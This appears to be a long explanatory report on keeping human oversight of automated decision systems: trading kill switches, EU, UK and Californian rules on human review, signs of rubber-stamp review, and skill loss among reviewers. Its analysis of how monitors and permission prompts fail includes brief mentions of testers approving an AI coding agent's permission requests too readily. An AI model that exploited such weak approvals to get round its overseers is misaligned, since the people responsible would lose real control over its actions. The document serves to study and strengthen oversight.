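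Knight had received a warning the previous October, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not ask whether others could send mistaken orders. The SEC concluded that having a second person check the update could have prevented the disaster.

### Automatic limits, and the rules that require them

Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, they would have passed the $2 million limit within the first second, before anyone could have read a warning. A person who stopped the router after five minutes would have done very well by comparison, but would still have left Knight with about $740 million of shares to unwind.

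People may not notice a fault, even in a simple setting. Baxter and Cartlidge (2013), in *Flying by the seat of their pants*, describe a laboratory market in which a bug made trading programs deal at prices far from the right level. The researchers running the experiment noticed the fault only when they later analysed the results.

Software therefore has to apply the first stop wherever losses can build up in seconds. The most direct control for Knight would have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) recommends this kind of check. Limits on individual orders aren't enough, because each small order can look normal while the total far exceeds what the customer asked for.

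The briefing also separates hard blocks from soft ones. Traders can't get around a hard block, even by getting a colleague's consent or splitting the order. A soft block is set at a lower level and warns traders but lets them continue, preferably after they re-enter the details. Soft blocks depend on people reading the warning, so they have the same weakness as the permission requests that Anthropic's testers approved too readily.

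People still set the limits that determine how much harm a fault can do. The lender's system normally approves about 55 of every 100 applications, give or take about five by chance. Software could hold all payouts once 75 of the latest 100 applications have been approved, which would rarely happen by chance. If a fault made the system approve every application it didn't refer, the hold would begin after about 57 applications, or just under an hour. With the limit at 85, the hold would begin after nearly an hour and a half.

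In the United States, the market access rule of 2010 covers brokers that connect directly to exchanges. They must have controls that block mistaken or duplicate orders and any that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and they must review these controls regularly. The chief executive must certify each year that the firm complies. Knight's chief executive had certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The firm paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* notes that the SEC had issued no formal guidance, so other brokers had to learn from the order what the agency expected. One lesson was that technicians need clear instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system.

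The EU regulation is more specific about what people must do. Firms must have a written policy for using the kill switch, train staff in the plan for disruptions, and test that plan every year. Compliance staff must either have access to the switch or be able at any time to reach someone who has it. If a strategy repeats itself more than a set number of times, the system must disable itself until a designated person turns it back on.

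Recent changes have mostly been to details. In the United States, the SEC extended the rule's record-keeping requirements in September 2025 without adding to them, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely* (2025). The New York Stock Exchange gave floor brokers more control over their limits and kill-switch settings in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *NYSE Brokers Get Risk Remote Control Upgrade* (2026).

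ESMA's briefing, published in February 2026, is not binding, but it shows national supervisors what to look for. It followed a review that found firms' practices differed and were not always robust. According to the briefing, a firm that uses another company's algorithm must be able to suspend it without that company's consent, a point that would matter to a lender too. The British regulator found similar variation in firms' compliance in its August 2025 review, which CMS's *FCA* summarises.

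### Tyler Capital, February 2017

The trading firm Tyler Capital stopped its trading program when nothing was wrong with its trades. Min and Borch reconstructed the event from interviews and internal documents. A ship dragging its anchor had cut both high-speed cables linking the firm's London office to the United States. The program ran on a server beside the exchange's computers near Chicago, so it could keep trading, but staff in London could no longer follow its orders closely.

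An automatic alert started a procedure the firm had written in advance. The head of trading led it, although other people at the firm knew more about the machine-learning models. The exchange offered a manual monitoring tool, which worked but was slightly slower. The head of trading tried it, judged it inadequate and used the kill switch. The process took about 30 minutes.

The cables were working again about 12 hours later. Staff then checked the entire system, compared the firm's records of its orders with extra care, and kept a backup network running for another 12 hours. They also reviewed how they had responded.

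Most algorithmic trading firms use the kill switch when losses grow too large, but Tyler used it because people could no longer see well enough to know whether there were losses. Losing that visibility is a good trigger for stopping any system that depends on monitoring, though managers can easily forget to write it down. If a lender's reports stop arriving, for example, nobody can tell whether its decisions are still good.

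The case has limits as a model. Tyler traded only its own money, so no customers were waiting for it to resume. Thirty minutes was quick enough only because the trades were sound. If Knight's losses grew steadily, it lost most of its $460 million in less than thirty minutes. Min and Borch expect a firm to respond much faster to a critical fault. They also note that their informants had an interest in appearing reliable, although the researchers checked the accounts against each other and against documents.

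To practise for worse events, Tyler hired a law firm in 2018 to simulate a disaster in which Tyler's strategies built up huge positions while the monitoring was broken. Staff had to loosen some controls to make the scenario possible. The lawyers judged the protections extremely strong, but Tyler still tightened some of its monitoring procedures afterwards.

The Senior Supervisors Group similarly wanted banks to document and test their "break glass" procedures for worst cases, and to report near-misses even if they lost no money. The lender can hold a cheap drill by stopping its system for half a day. About 250 applications would arrive, the underwriters would decide 50, and the system would clear the rest the next morning. Managers would learn whether the switch holds payouts and whether the person on duty knows where to find it.

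### When many firms stop at once

A stop that protects one firm can harm others. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American shares lost about $1 trillion in less than half an hour and then mostly recovered. Min and Borch write that it began with a mutual fund's algorithm selling 75,000 futures contracts worth $4.1 billion. Futures are contracts to buy or sell later at an agreed price, and these tracked the S&P 500 share index. Fast trading programs detected the selling, predicted that prices would fall and sold as well.

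At the same time, the New York Stock Exchange's public price data fell behind, by more than 20 seconds on average for some shares. Trading firms use that data to check the faster feeds they buy directly, and many programs paused automatically when the two disagreed. Other firms stopped because they had reached their loss limits. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes regulators' findings that some feared a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about.

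Each pause was prudent, but together the pauses removed buyers. Suppose ten firms each offer to buy 100 shares at every one-cent step in price. An order to sell 5,000 shares pushes the price down five cents. If eight of the firms have paused, the same order pushes it down 25 cents. That larger fall may reach other firms' loss limits and cause them to sell or pause too.

Researchers disagree about how much these pauses mattered. Staff of the two American market regulators concluded that pauses over mismatched data did not play a dominant role, but later researchers cited by Min and Borch argue that the data problem was critical.

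A pause may also have ended the fall. The Chicago exchange where the futures traded had software that halted trading for five seconds when prices moved too far. CME Group, which runs the exchange, testified that the futures stopped falling at that moment, while shares went on falling steeply. The company was judging its own safeguard, and one recovery can't prove that the pause caused it. But the explanation is plausible, because an exchange-wide pause stops buyers and sellers together, whereas a single firm that withdraws leaves sellers with fewer buyers.

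### Whether discipline can prevent accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1980s that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. Their parts interact in ways nobody expects, and they are tightly coupled, meaning that one part's output immediately becomes another's input, leaving no time to intervene. Perrow thought extra safety devices often made matters worse, because they make people overconfident and add more parts that can interact. Financial markets fit this description well. The pauses in the Flash Crash were safety devices. Studies that Min and Borch cite estimate that about 14 much smaller flash crashes happen every trading day.

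Other researchers studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that these organisations look hard for small failures, distrust simple explanations and let the people with the relevant expertise take charge in a crisis. On this view, most accidents come from poor management. The Knight case supports this, because the firm's failures were ordinary and a second technician might have caught the missed server in minutes.

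Neither side's cases settle the question. Researchers chose the reliable organisations for their good records. Most were also public bodies without competitors, whereas a trading firm that pauses too often loses business. Perrow's theory explains why accidents will happen but not how many better management could prevent.

Min and Borch conclude that markets need both disciplined firms and rules for the market as a whole. One possible rule would require market makers, firms that continually offer to buy and sell, to stay in the market during a crisis. Under the London Stock Exchange's standard agreement, market makers in derivatives have to be present for only half of a normal day. But a stricter duty would conflict with the kill switch, because it could oblige a firm in Tyler's position to keep trading while it could not watch its system.

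A lender's decisions are much less tightly coupled than those in trading, because applications can wait and one wrong approval doesn't cause another lender to make one. Good management should therefore prevent a larger share of accidents in lending than it could in trading. The exception is when lenders share a supplier. If ten lenders rent the same model and all have to stop using it on the same day, their applicants will struggle to borrow elsewhere.

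### Deciding cases while the system is off

Suppose the lender's system is off for five working days and 2,500 applications arrive. The five underwriters decide 500 at the old pace, leaving 2,000. Clearing those by hand would take another 20 working days, even if no new applications came in.

The lender can hold spare capacity in several ways. The comparison below assumes one such stop a year. Of the applicants left waiting, 55% would have qualified for a loan, and a fifth of those borrow elsewhere. The lender loses a profit of 200 on each one who does, which averages 22 for every applicant in the queue.

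| Arrangement | Yearly cost | Cost of the stop | Left waiting | Extra cost per applicant spared the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 0 | 44,000 | 2,000 | – |
| 20 extra underwriters | 1,440,000 | 0 | 0 | 698 |
| Ten trained colleagues from other departments | 72,000 | 42,500 | 1,250 | 94 |
| An outside firm on call | 36,000 | 62,000 | 1,000 | 54 |
| A simple written rule | 7,200 | 55,000 | 1,000 | 18 |

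The ten colleagues practise for two days a month, which costs 300 a day for each of them. They decide only 15 applications a day because they are out of practice, and their own work, worth 15,000, goes undone while the system is stopped. The outside firm charges 3,000 a month, plus 40 for each of 1,000 applications. The simple rule also handles 1,000 applications. It approves people with clean records and refuses those with recent missed payments or too much debt. Of the 550 loans made under the rule, 5% default instead of about 3%, so each loan earns 60 less on average. An analyst spends two days a month testing the rule.

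No reserve saves enough business to cover its cost. Managers have to decide whether sparing an applicant the wait is worth 18, 54 or 94, and it may well be if the applicant needs the money urgently. The simple rule is the cheapest reserve but also the most fragile. If the lender stopped the system because software was misreading payslips, the rule would use the same wrong incomes, and only people could read the original payslips.

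A lender can also prepare for an emergency by employing extra people on work that can wait. Two more underwriters would cost 144,000 a year and could do the monthly audit of 600 decisions, which takes 30 working days. In an emergency they could put the audit aside and decide 200 applications. This is only a tenth of the queue, but the lender also gets the audit, and the underwriters have been judging applications all month.

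### Restarting

The lender can test the repaired system on the 500 applications that underwriters decided by hand. The system can score them without acting on the results, and a validator can look into the cases where it disagrees with the underwriters. Staff also have to review decisions the system made before it was stopped. If the fault began three days before anyone noticed, the system made about 1,350 decisions in that time. Rescoring them all with the repaired system shows which ones would change, and underwriters can start with those.

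Releasing the whole queue at once could overload the system, which would receive 2,500 applications on the first day, five times the usual number. The EU regulation requires trading firms to test their systems at twice the highest volume of the previous six months, but even a lender that did the same would not have tested for this load. If the lender instead adds 500 queued applications to each day's new ones, it will clear the queue in four days. The system would refer about 100 applications a day, the most that five underwriters can decide at the old pace. If these prove harder than ordinary files, the lender will have to release the queue more slowly.

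## What the law asks of the people in charge

The American guidance on bank models and the European trading rules mainly protect firms and markets. Other laws protect individuals subject to automated decisions, such as loan applicants and employees. These laws mostly allow automation but require people to carry out certain tasks alongside it, and an organisation needs records to prove that those tasks were done.

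| Law | Decisions it covers | Work for people | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation, Article 22 | Fully automated decisions with serious effects | Hear the applicant and reconsider the decision on request | The legal ground for automating, and the result of each request |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk uses, including credit scoring | Watch the system, and disregard or stop it when necessary | Who oversees the system, their training, and the system's logs |
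| UK data protection law, Articles 22A to 22D | Fully automated decisions with serious effects | Offer similar safeguards, or have a person judge every case before the decision takes effect | What that person did in each case |
| California's SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal of employees | Corroborate the system's output before using it | The supporting evidence and the notice to the employee |

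### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, quotes European guidance that the reviewer needs "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision".

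The example lender's system refuses about 3,500 applicants a month. If 5% of them ask for a review, the underwriters have 175 more files, or about nine days' work at the old pace. If 20% ask, the reviews take 35 days. Referrals take another 50 days and the monthly audit of 600 decisions takes 30, for a total of 115. The five underwriters have only 100 days between them, so a lender that tells applicants clearly about this right may have to hire.

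In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to scores that one company supplies to another. A German bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because the bank didn't know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA said it hadn't made the decision.

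The court did not define "strongly" numerically. If a lender refuses 98 of every 100 applicants whose purchased score is below a certain level, it will struggle to argue that the score was only one factor among several. Even that figure isn't conclusive, because most of the 98 may be people no careful underwriter would lend to. The lender would need files showing what else its underwriters considered.

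### The AI Act and its new dates

The AI Act classes scoring people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires the company that builds such a system to design it so that people can understand its limits, notice faults, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to monitor its performance, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A lender that builds its own model has both sets of duties. Neither article specifies what share of errors the overseers must catch.

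The EU has postponed these duties. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit assessment and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The original date for the Annex III uses was 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review.

A system already in use by the new date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private lender that launched its system in 2026 could stay outside these rules for years by leaving the design alone, which is an unfortunate incentive to keep an ageing model. The amendments also weakened a general duty on training. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now have to take measures to support that understanding.

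### The United Kingdom's choice between judging and safeguards

The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

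*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the regulator, the ICO, explains what makes human involvement meaningful. The person must review the decision while the outcome can still change, be able to influence that outcome, and have the discretion and authority to change it. They must also be trained in the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant facts into account. Every decision needs this involvement before it takes effect, so spot checks are not enough, because some people's cases would go unchecked. Helping to design the system doesn't count either.

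The draft classifies the automatic refusal of an online credit application as a significant decision. The lender's 9,000 automated decisions would count as solely automated even if underwriters audited 600 of them every month. Judging all 9,000 properly would take 450 working days, so the lender would do better to treat them as solely automated and offer the safeguards. Applicants would then get information about the decision and a chance to respond, contest it and have a person intervene.

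The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers it examined thought their recruitment software only supported decisions, because a manager made the final selection. In one case, the software marked candidates red, amber or green. The manager had been trained to review every score, but studied the green candidates and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them, so the people who most needed a real review didn't get one. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated.

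The guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). It will feed into a statutory code that courts must take into account.

### California's SB 947

California's governor signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 July 2027. It protects employees, so at a California lender it would cover the underwriters but not the loan applicants. Its rules on human review cover discipline and dismissal, not hiring or pay.

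The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids an employer to rely solely on an automated system for either kind of decision. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must have a person corroborate the decision. That person may use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files, the employee's work, evaluations and witness interviews. If the employer can't corroborate the output, or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employee must receive written notice that a system was the primary basis for the decision and that a person corroborated it. The employee can also ask for a description of the data about them that the system used.

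Corroboration may turn out to be a weak test. Suppose software recommends dismissing the underwriter from the earlier example, whose loans defaulted 16% of the time against a team average of 10%. A manager can confirm the 16% from the loan records but can't tell from them whether it was bad luck. If the software had attributed a colleague's loans to this underwriter, the records might contain the same mistake. Reading the underwriter's files would be a much better check, which the law allows but doesn't require.

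An earlier version of the bill was stricter and required a human reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", according to a California Legislature committee analysis from June 2026. Digests of earlier drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators also removed workers' rights to sue for damages and to get a copy of 12 months of their data.

The law doesn't define "solely" or "primarily", so employers may argue that a score was only one consideration. But once someone shows that an employer used a system to make such a decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The penalty is $500 per violation, so 40 unlawful dismissals would cost $20,000 if each counted once. Courts can also award punitive damages and legal fees.

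### Twelve mistaken assumptions

All these laws depend on people being able to do the work. In September 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, examined that premise in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. The paper lists twelve assumptions that the EDPS considers mistaken or too optimistic. The right-hand column gives an example of how each could fail at the lender.

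| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The system will operate only in the conditions it was designed for | Applicants arrive with a kind of work contract the model has never seen |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | It misreads a payslip and gives a confident score |
| Automation does not influence people's judgement | A low risk score makes a thin file look safe |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | The underwriter signs whatever the system recommends |
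| The person has the authority to decide | A sales manager complains about every refusal |
| People and machines do better together | The underwriter reverses more right decisions than wrong ones |
| The person has the means to override | The money goes out before the file opens |
| Explanations improve oversight | "Steady income" sounds convincing, but the income is wrong |
| Oversight can make up for a poor system | Managers launch a weak model because someone will check it |
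| The person knows what to do | Nobody has explained when to override |
| The person is able to do it | Five underwriters have to confirm 3,500 refusals a month |
| The person intends to protect those affected | A bonus depends on the number of files cleared |

The EDPS supports the list with real failures. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The point about explanations is based on an experiment with 220 clinicians who chose antidepressants for fictional patients. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with an easily understood explanation.

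Most of the other examples are well-known scandals, which show that each assumption can fail but not how often it does.

### The checklist at the example lender

In May 2026 the EDPS turned this analysis into a self-assessment, its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. The checklist is for EU institutions and is not a test of legal compliance, but most of it would suit a lender.

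| Condition | What the checklist suggests | What the lender could do and record |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | A list of skills for each role, training on known failures, and tests without the system | Have each underwriter decide 20 old files a quarter with the scores hidden, and keep the results |
| Time | A maximum workload per shift, with no other tasks during oversight | Cap reviews at 20 files a day and log the time each one takes |
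| Information | Plain-language reasons and a confidence score | Show the original payslip beside the income that the software read, and log which documents the underwriter opens |
| Authority | Overriding as part of the job description, and a right to stop the system without reprisal | Write both into the job description, and check later how managers treated the people who used them |
| Disagreement | Records of every override, and of how often reviewers disagree with each other | Have two underwriters decide the same 50 files separately each month |

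The work in the last row takes only two and a half extra working days. If two underwriters normally disagree on one file in ten, the chance that they agree on all 50 files is about 0.5%. Complete agreement would suggest that one of them is copying the other, or that both are copying the system.

The checklist gives sampling 10% of logged decisions as an example. A fixed percentage is a poor guide, because what a sample can reveal depends mainly on how many cases it contains. At the lender, 10% is 900 files. Deciding them again from scratch would take 45 of the underwriters' 100 days, and referrals already take 50. A small agency that makes 200 decisions a month would sample 20, and if 2% of its decisions were wrong, its sample would contain no errors in two months out of three.

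The EDPS also suggests planting errors to keep reviewers alert. Airport security already does this with software that inserts fake threats into X-ray images of bags and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them.

Very few overrides can be a sign of careless review, but the checklist also includes a warning that a system needing frequent intervention is not fit to use. A lender has to find out whether the overrides were right, because aiming for a number in the middle won't satisfy both concerns.

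### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that they fail to protect people and also do harm. People mostly can't perform the oversight the policies require. Yet the policies make faulty and controversial systems easier to adopt, because officials can answer critics by pointing to the person who has the final say. That person can also take the blame when the system fails, which protects the system. Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

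Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments, fits the argument. According to the EDPS, many staff sent debt notices without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. But a careful review might not have helped much, because the method itself was wrong, and a clerk who checked the arithmetic would have found it correct. The scheme spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months of work and then claimed benefits honestly would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight on benefits.

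Green proposes making institutions, rather than individual reviewers, responsible for oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public would then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The EDPS accepts much of this. It warns that relying on a person as the last safeguard risks legitimising defective systems. It wants public evaluation before launch and bans on systems that violate fundamental rights. But it keeps human oversight as one safeguard among several. It draws on the legal scholar Johann Laux, who would design oversight on the assumption that overseers may be biased or mistaken. His proposals include rotating overseers, having several people decide together, publishing tests of how well they perform, and letting those affected go to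 court.

Another reply is that oversight depends as much on relations between people as on the software the reviewer uses. The EDPS traces many failures to managers, targets and fear of the consequences of disagreeing. The software already let the Polish advisers override the algorithm, so a better interface would have done little for those whose managers had forbidden overrides. Green's first claim therefore seems too general, since some people who fail at oversight might succeed under a different manager. But this doesn't justify the policies he criticises, since few managers will change their behaviour merely because a law requires a human reviewer.

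The experiments on reviewers mostly support Green where people have to check everything. They are weaker evidence against using people for narrower tasks, such as reviewing a few hundred files that a second model has flagged. His remedy also suits public agencies better than private firms, because the public doesn't vote on a lender's credit model. A lender can still adopt his demand for evidence by testing underwriters with planted mistakes before relying on them to catch real ones. Managers could then decide whether the system was safe enough, given how many errors the underwriters caught.

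### Telling a real review from a nominal one

Suppose the lender tells a regulator that underwriters confirm all 3,500 refusals before the letters go out. After handling the referrals, the underwriters have 50 eight-hour working days left, which allows about seven minutes for each refusal. They used to spend 24 minutes on each application. The regulator can work this out from the staff list, and then has good reason to ask for the logs.

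| Evidence | Sign of a nominal review | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Time per file | 20 seconds, however long the file is | One fact may settle many refusals |
| Documents opened | Reviewers open the files of likely approvals but not of likely refusals | The screen may already show the main facts |
| Overrides | None in several hundred files | The system may be very accurate |
| Written reasons | The same sentence in every file | Many cases may really be alike |
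| Management | Targets count cleared files, or staff who override get into trouble | Little, if the emails and appraisals are clear |
| Timing | The letter goes out before the review | Nothing, unless the lender can still reverse the decision |

Regulators have long worried about reviewers who routinely agree with a system. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the ICO warned that if such reviewers can't show they genuinely assessed the cases, their decisions may count as solely automated. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, and neither does the 97% approval rate for the coding agent's requests.

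Finding no overrides at all is stronger evidence of a nominal review, provided there are enough files. Suppose 2% of the refusals are wrong and an attentive underwriter corrects 60% of those. The underwriter would then change at least 1.2% of decisions. The chance of changing none is 0.988^*n* for *n* files, which is 55% for 50 files but less than 3% for 300. A regulator who finds no overrides in 300 files could have someone else decide 100 of them without seeing the earlier answers. If the second person would reverse six refusals for reasons that are plain from the documents, the first review was probably nominal. Planted errors provide similar evidence only if the lender used them before the inspection.

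A court usually has to decide about one applicant, so the log for that person's file matters more than good averages, which don't prove that the applicant got a review. If the applicant sent a letter from a new employer and the underwriter confirmed the refusal after 15 seconds without opening the letter, the lender will find it hard to argue that anyone considered it.

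## Keeping the skill to judge

A genuine review needs a reviewer who could have decided the case without the system. The example lender had such people when it automated, because its underwriters had been deciding applications for years. But they may get worse at deciding a whole application from the documents, because they now seldom do it. They may also no longer know enough about the system to tell when it is wrong. When they retire, the lender may not find replacements who have learned either skill.

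These losses don't always occur together. A retired underwriter who returned for an emergency could decide applications by hand but wouldn't know that the software misreads payslips from one payroll company, while a new analyst might know about the payslips but be unable to judge the applicant. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) distinguishes knowing what counts as success from the skill of checking a system's output, and predicts that the second will fade without practice. In its discussion of medical training, *AI as Teammate* (2026) uses "deskilling" only for the loss of a skill that someone once had. The remedy for that is simple in principle, because the person can resume practising, but a beginner who never learned the skill has no earlier practice to resume.

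### Endoscopists in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors, with an average of nearly 28 years' experience, at four Polish centres that introduced AI detection software in late 2021. The software was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. In the three months before the software was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it, a fall of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

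A before-and-after comparison can pick up the effects of other changes, such as the large rise in examinations here, from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors may have been more hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, and more of them were men. The result held after adjustment for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was missing from the records in more than a third of cases.

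Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, which could partly be unusually good figures returning to normal. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, though they are too rare for the study to rule out a decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives seasonal variation as another possible explanation and treats the finding as an early signal. Its search found no other direct evidence on whether clinicians lose skill.

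If AI did cause the fall, lack of practice probably wasn't the reason. The doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI, and the number they did without it was only about 18% lower than in the earlier period. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to help become less motivated and focused when they work without it. More practice alone might not fix this.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 examinations. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

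| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 past examinations | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was clearly better or worse at the end than at the start. The less experienced doctors' apparent gain disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination, because the doctors who found the fewest polyps did few of the examinations in the last phase. But the trial can't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

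Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. If so, a lender would face the most risk in the first days after its system stopped unexpectedly. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a Japanese study in which unaided detection did not decline over three years. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on their own than doctors who had trained without it, though the comparison involved only six people.

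### Pilots' hands and heads

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off more and more of the automation. Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that the pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

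The experiment tested the same pilots at different levels of automation, but not before and after years of using it, so some of the weakness may always have been there. Still, it suggests that people can keep the manual part of a skill while losing the thinking that goes with it, and underwriting consists almost entirely of thinking.

### Learning with an assistant

Most recent trials outside medicine tested whether people learned something new, so they apply more to recruits than to experienced staff. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) collects many of these trials, with results ranging from clear harm to clear benefit.

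| Who was learning | What the AI did | Result without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Professional software engineers, a new code library | Helped them with the work | 17% lower on a quiz |
| About 1,000 high-school pupils, maths | Acted as an ordinary chatbot | 17% lower in an exam |
| Pupils in the same maths trial | Gave hints and withheld solutions | No detectable difference |
| 211 students, in a supervised test | Was available while they studied | 0.27 standard deviations higher |
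| 968 people, expressing empathy | Judged and guided their attempts | 0.98 standard deviations higher |

The engineers also did not save a significant amount of time. In the maths trial, the version that gave hints raised practice scores by 127%, compared with 48% for the ordinary chatbot, so withholding the answers did not make the tool less useful.

The supervised test comes from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). The gain was smaller a week later. Some students had broken the test's rules, but the effect was still between 0.15 and 0.27 when they were excluded. Students who asked the assistant to explain ideas gained most, and those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they could no longer use it.

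Fan thinks the results depend on who does the thinking, but stresses that this is unproven. The researchers assigned the tools at random, but people chose how to use them, so stronger students may simply prefer explanations. The same doubt applies to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), in which people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Signs of relying on AI during practice were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to teams for elite contests, where people have to perform without AI.

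The puzzle study also found that people's scores with AI overstated what they could later do alone, so a manager who looks only at a recruit's output would miss the problem. On this evidence, a lender should give recruits software that comments on a decision after they have made it, and test them regularly with the software off.

### How beginners pay for their training

New underwriters used to practise on easy files, such as an application from a nurse with a steady salary and no debts, but the system now decides those. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that people who start out with such tools may never develop the skills they would need to take over from them.

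By working on the easy files, beginners also compensated the firm for their training. Economists have long asked why a firm would teach skills that a worker can take to a competitor. *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2013) explains this as an exchange of training for work. The model assumes that the novice has no money, can't make a binding promise to pay later, and may leave at any time with whatever they have learned. It also assumes that the expert can teach at any speed and at no cost. If the expert taught everything on the first day, the novice would leave, so the expert teaches gradually and keeps what the novice produces until the training ends.

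Let *F* be the yearly value of a fully trained person's work, *T* the length of training in years and *r* the yearly discount rate, which measures how much less people value money that comes later. The novice stays only if finishing is worth at least as much as leaving now. Someone with all *T* years ahead will therefore stay only if they could earn no more than *F* × e^(−*rT*) a year elsewhere, where e is about 2.718. That sets how much the firm can teach at the start. As the training goes on, the novice's output can grow at rate *r*, and the firm's total gain in today's money is

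*T* × *F* × e^(−*rT*).

A longer apprenticeship gives the firm more years of work, but it has to begin with a less capable novice. The firm gains most when the apprenticeship's length, *T*, is 1/*r*, where *r* is the discount rate. At a rate of 20%, that is five years. The firm then starts by teaching the novice, for free, enough to produce 1/e (about 37%) of a trained person's output. Garicano and Rayo (2017) call this the "1/e rule".

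Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, add software that does the simpler work almost for free. A novice's work then has no value to the firm until they can outperform the software, so the firm has to give away more training at the start and has less left to sell. But AI may also make fully trained people more productive. The table applies the formula above to both effects.

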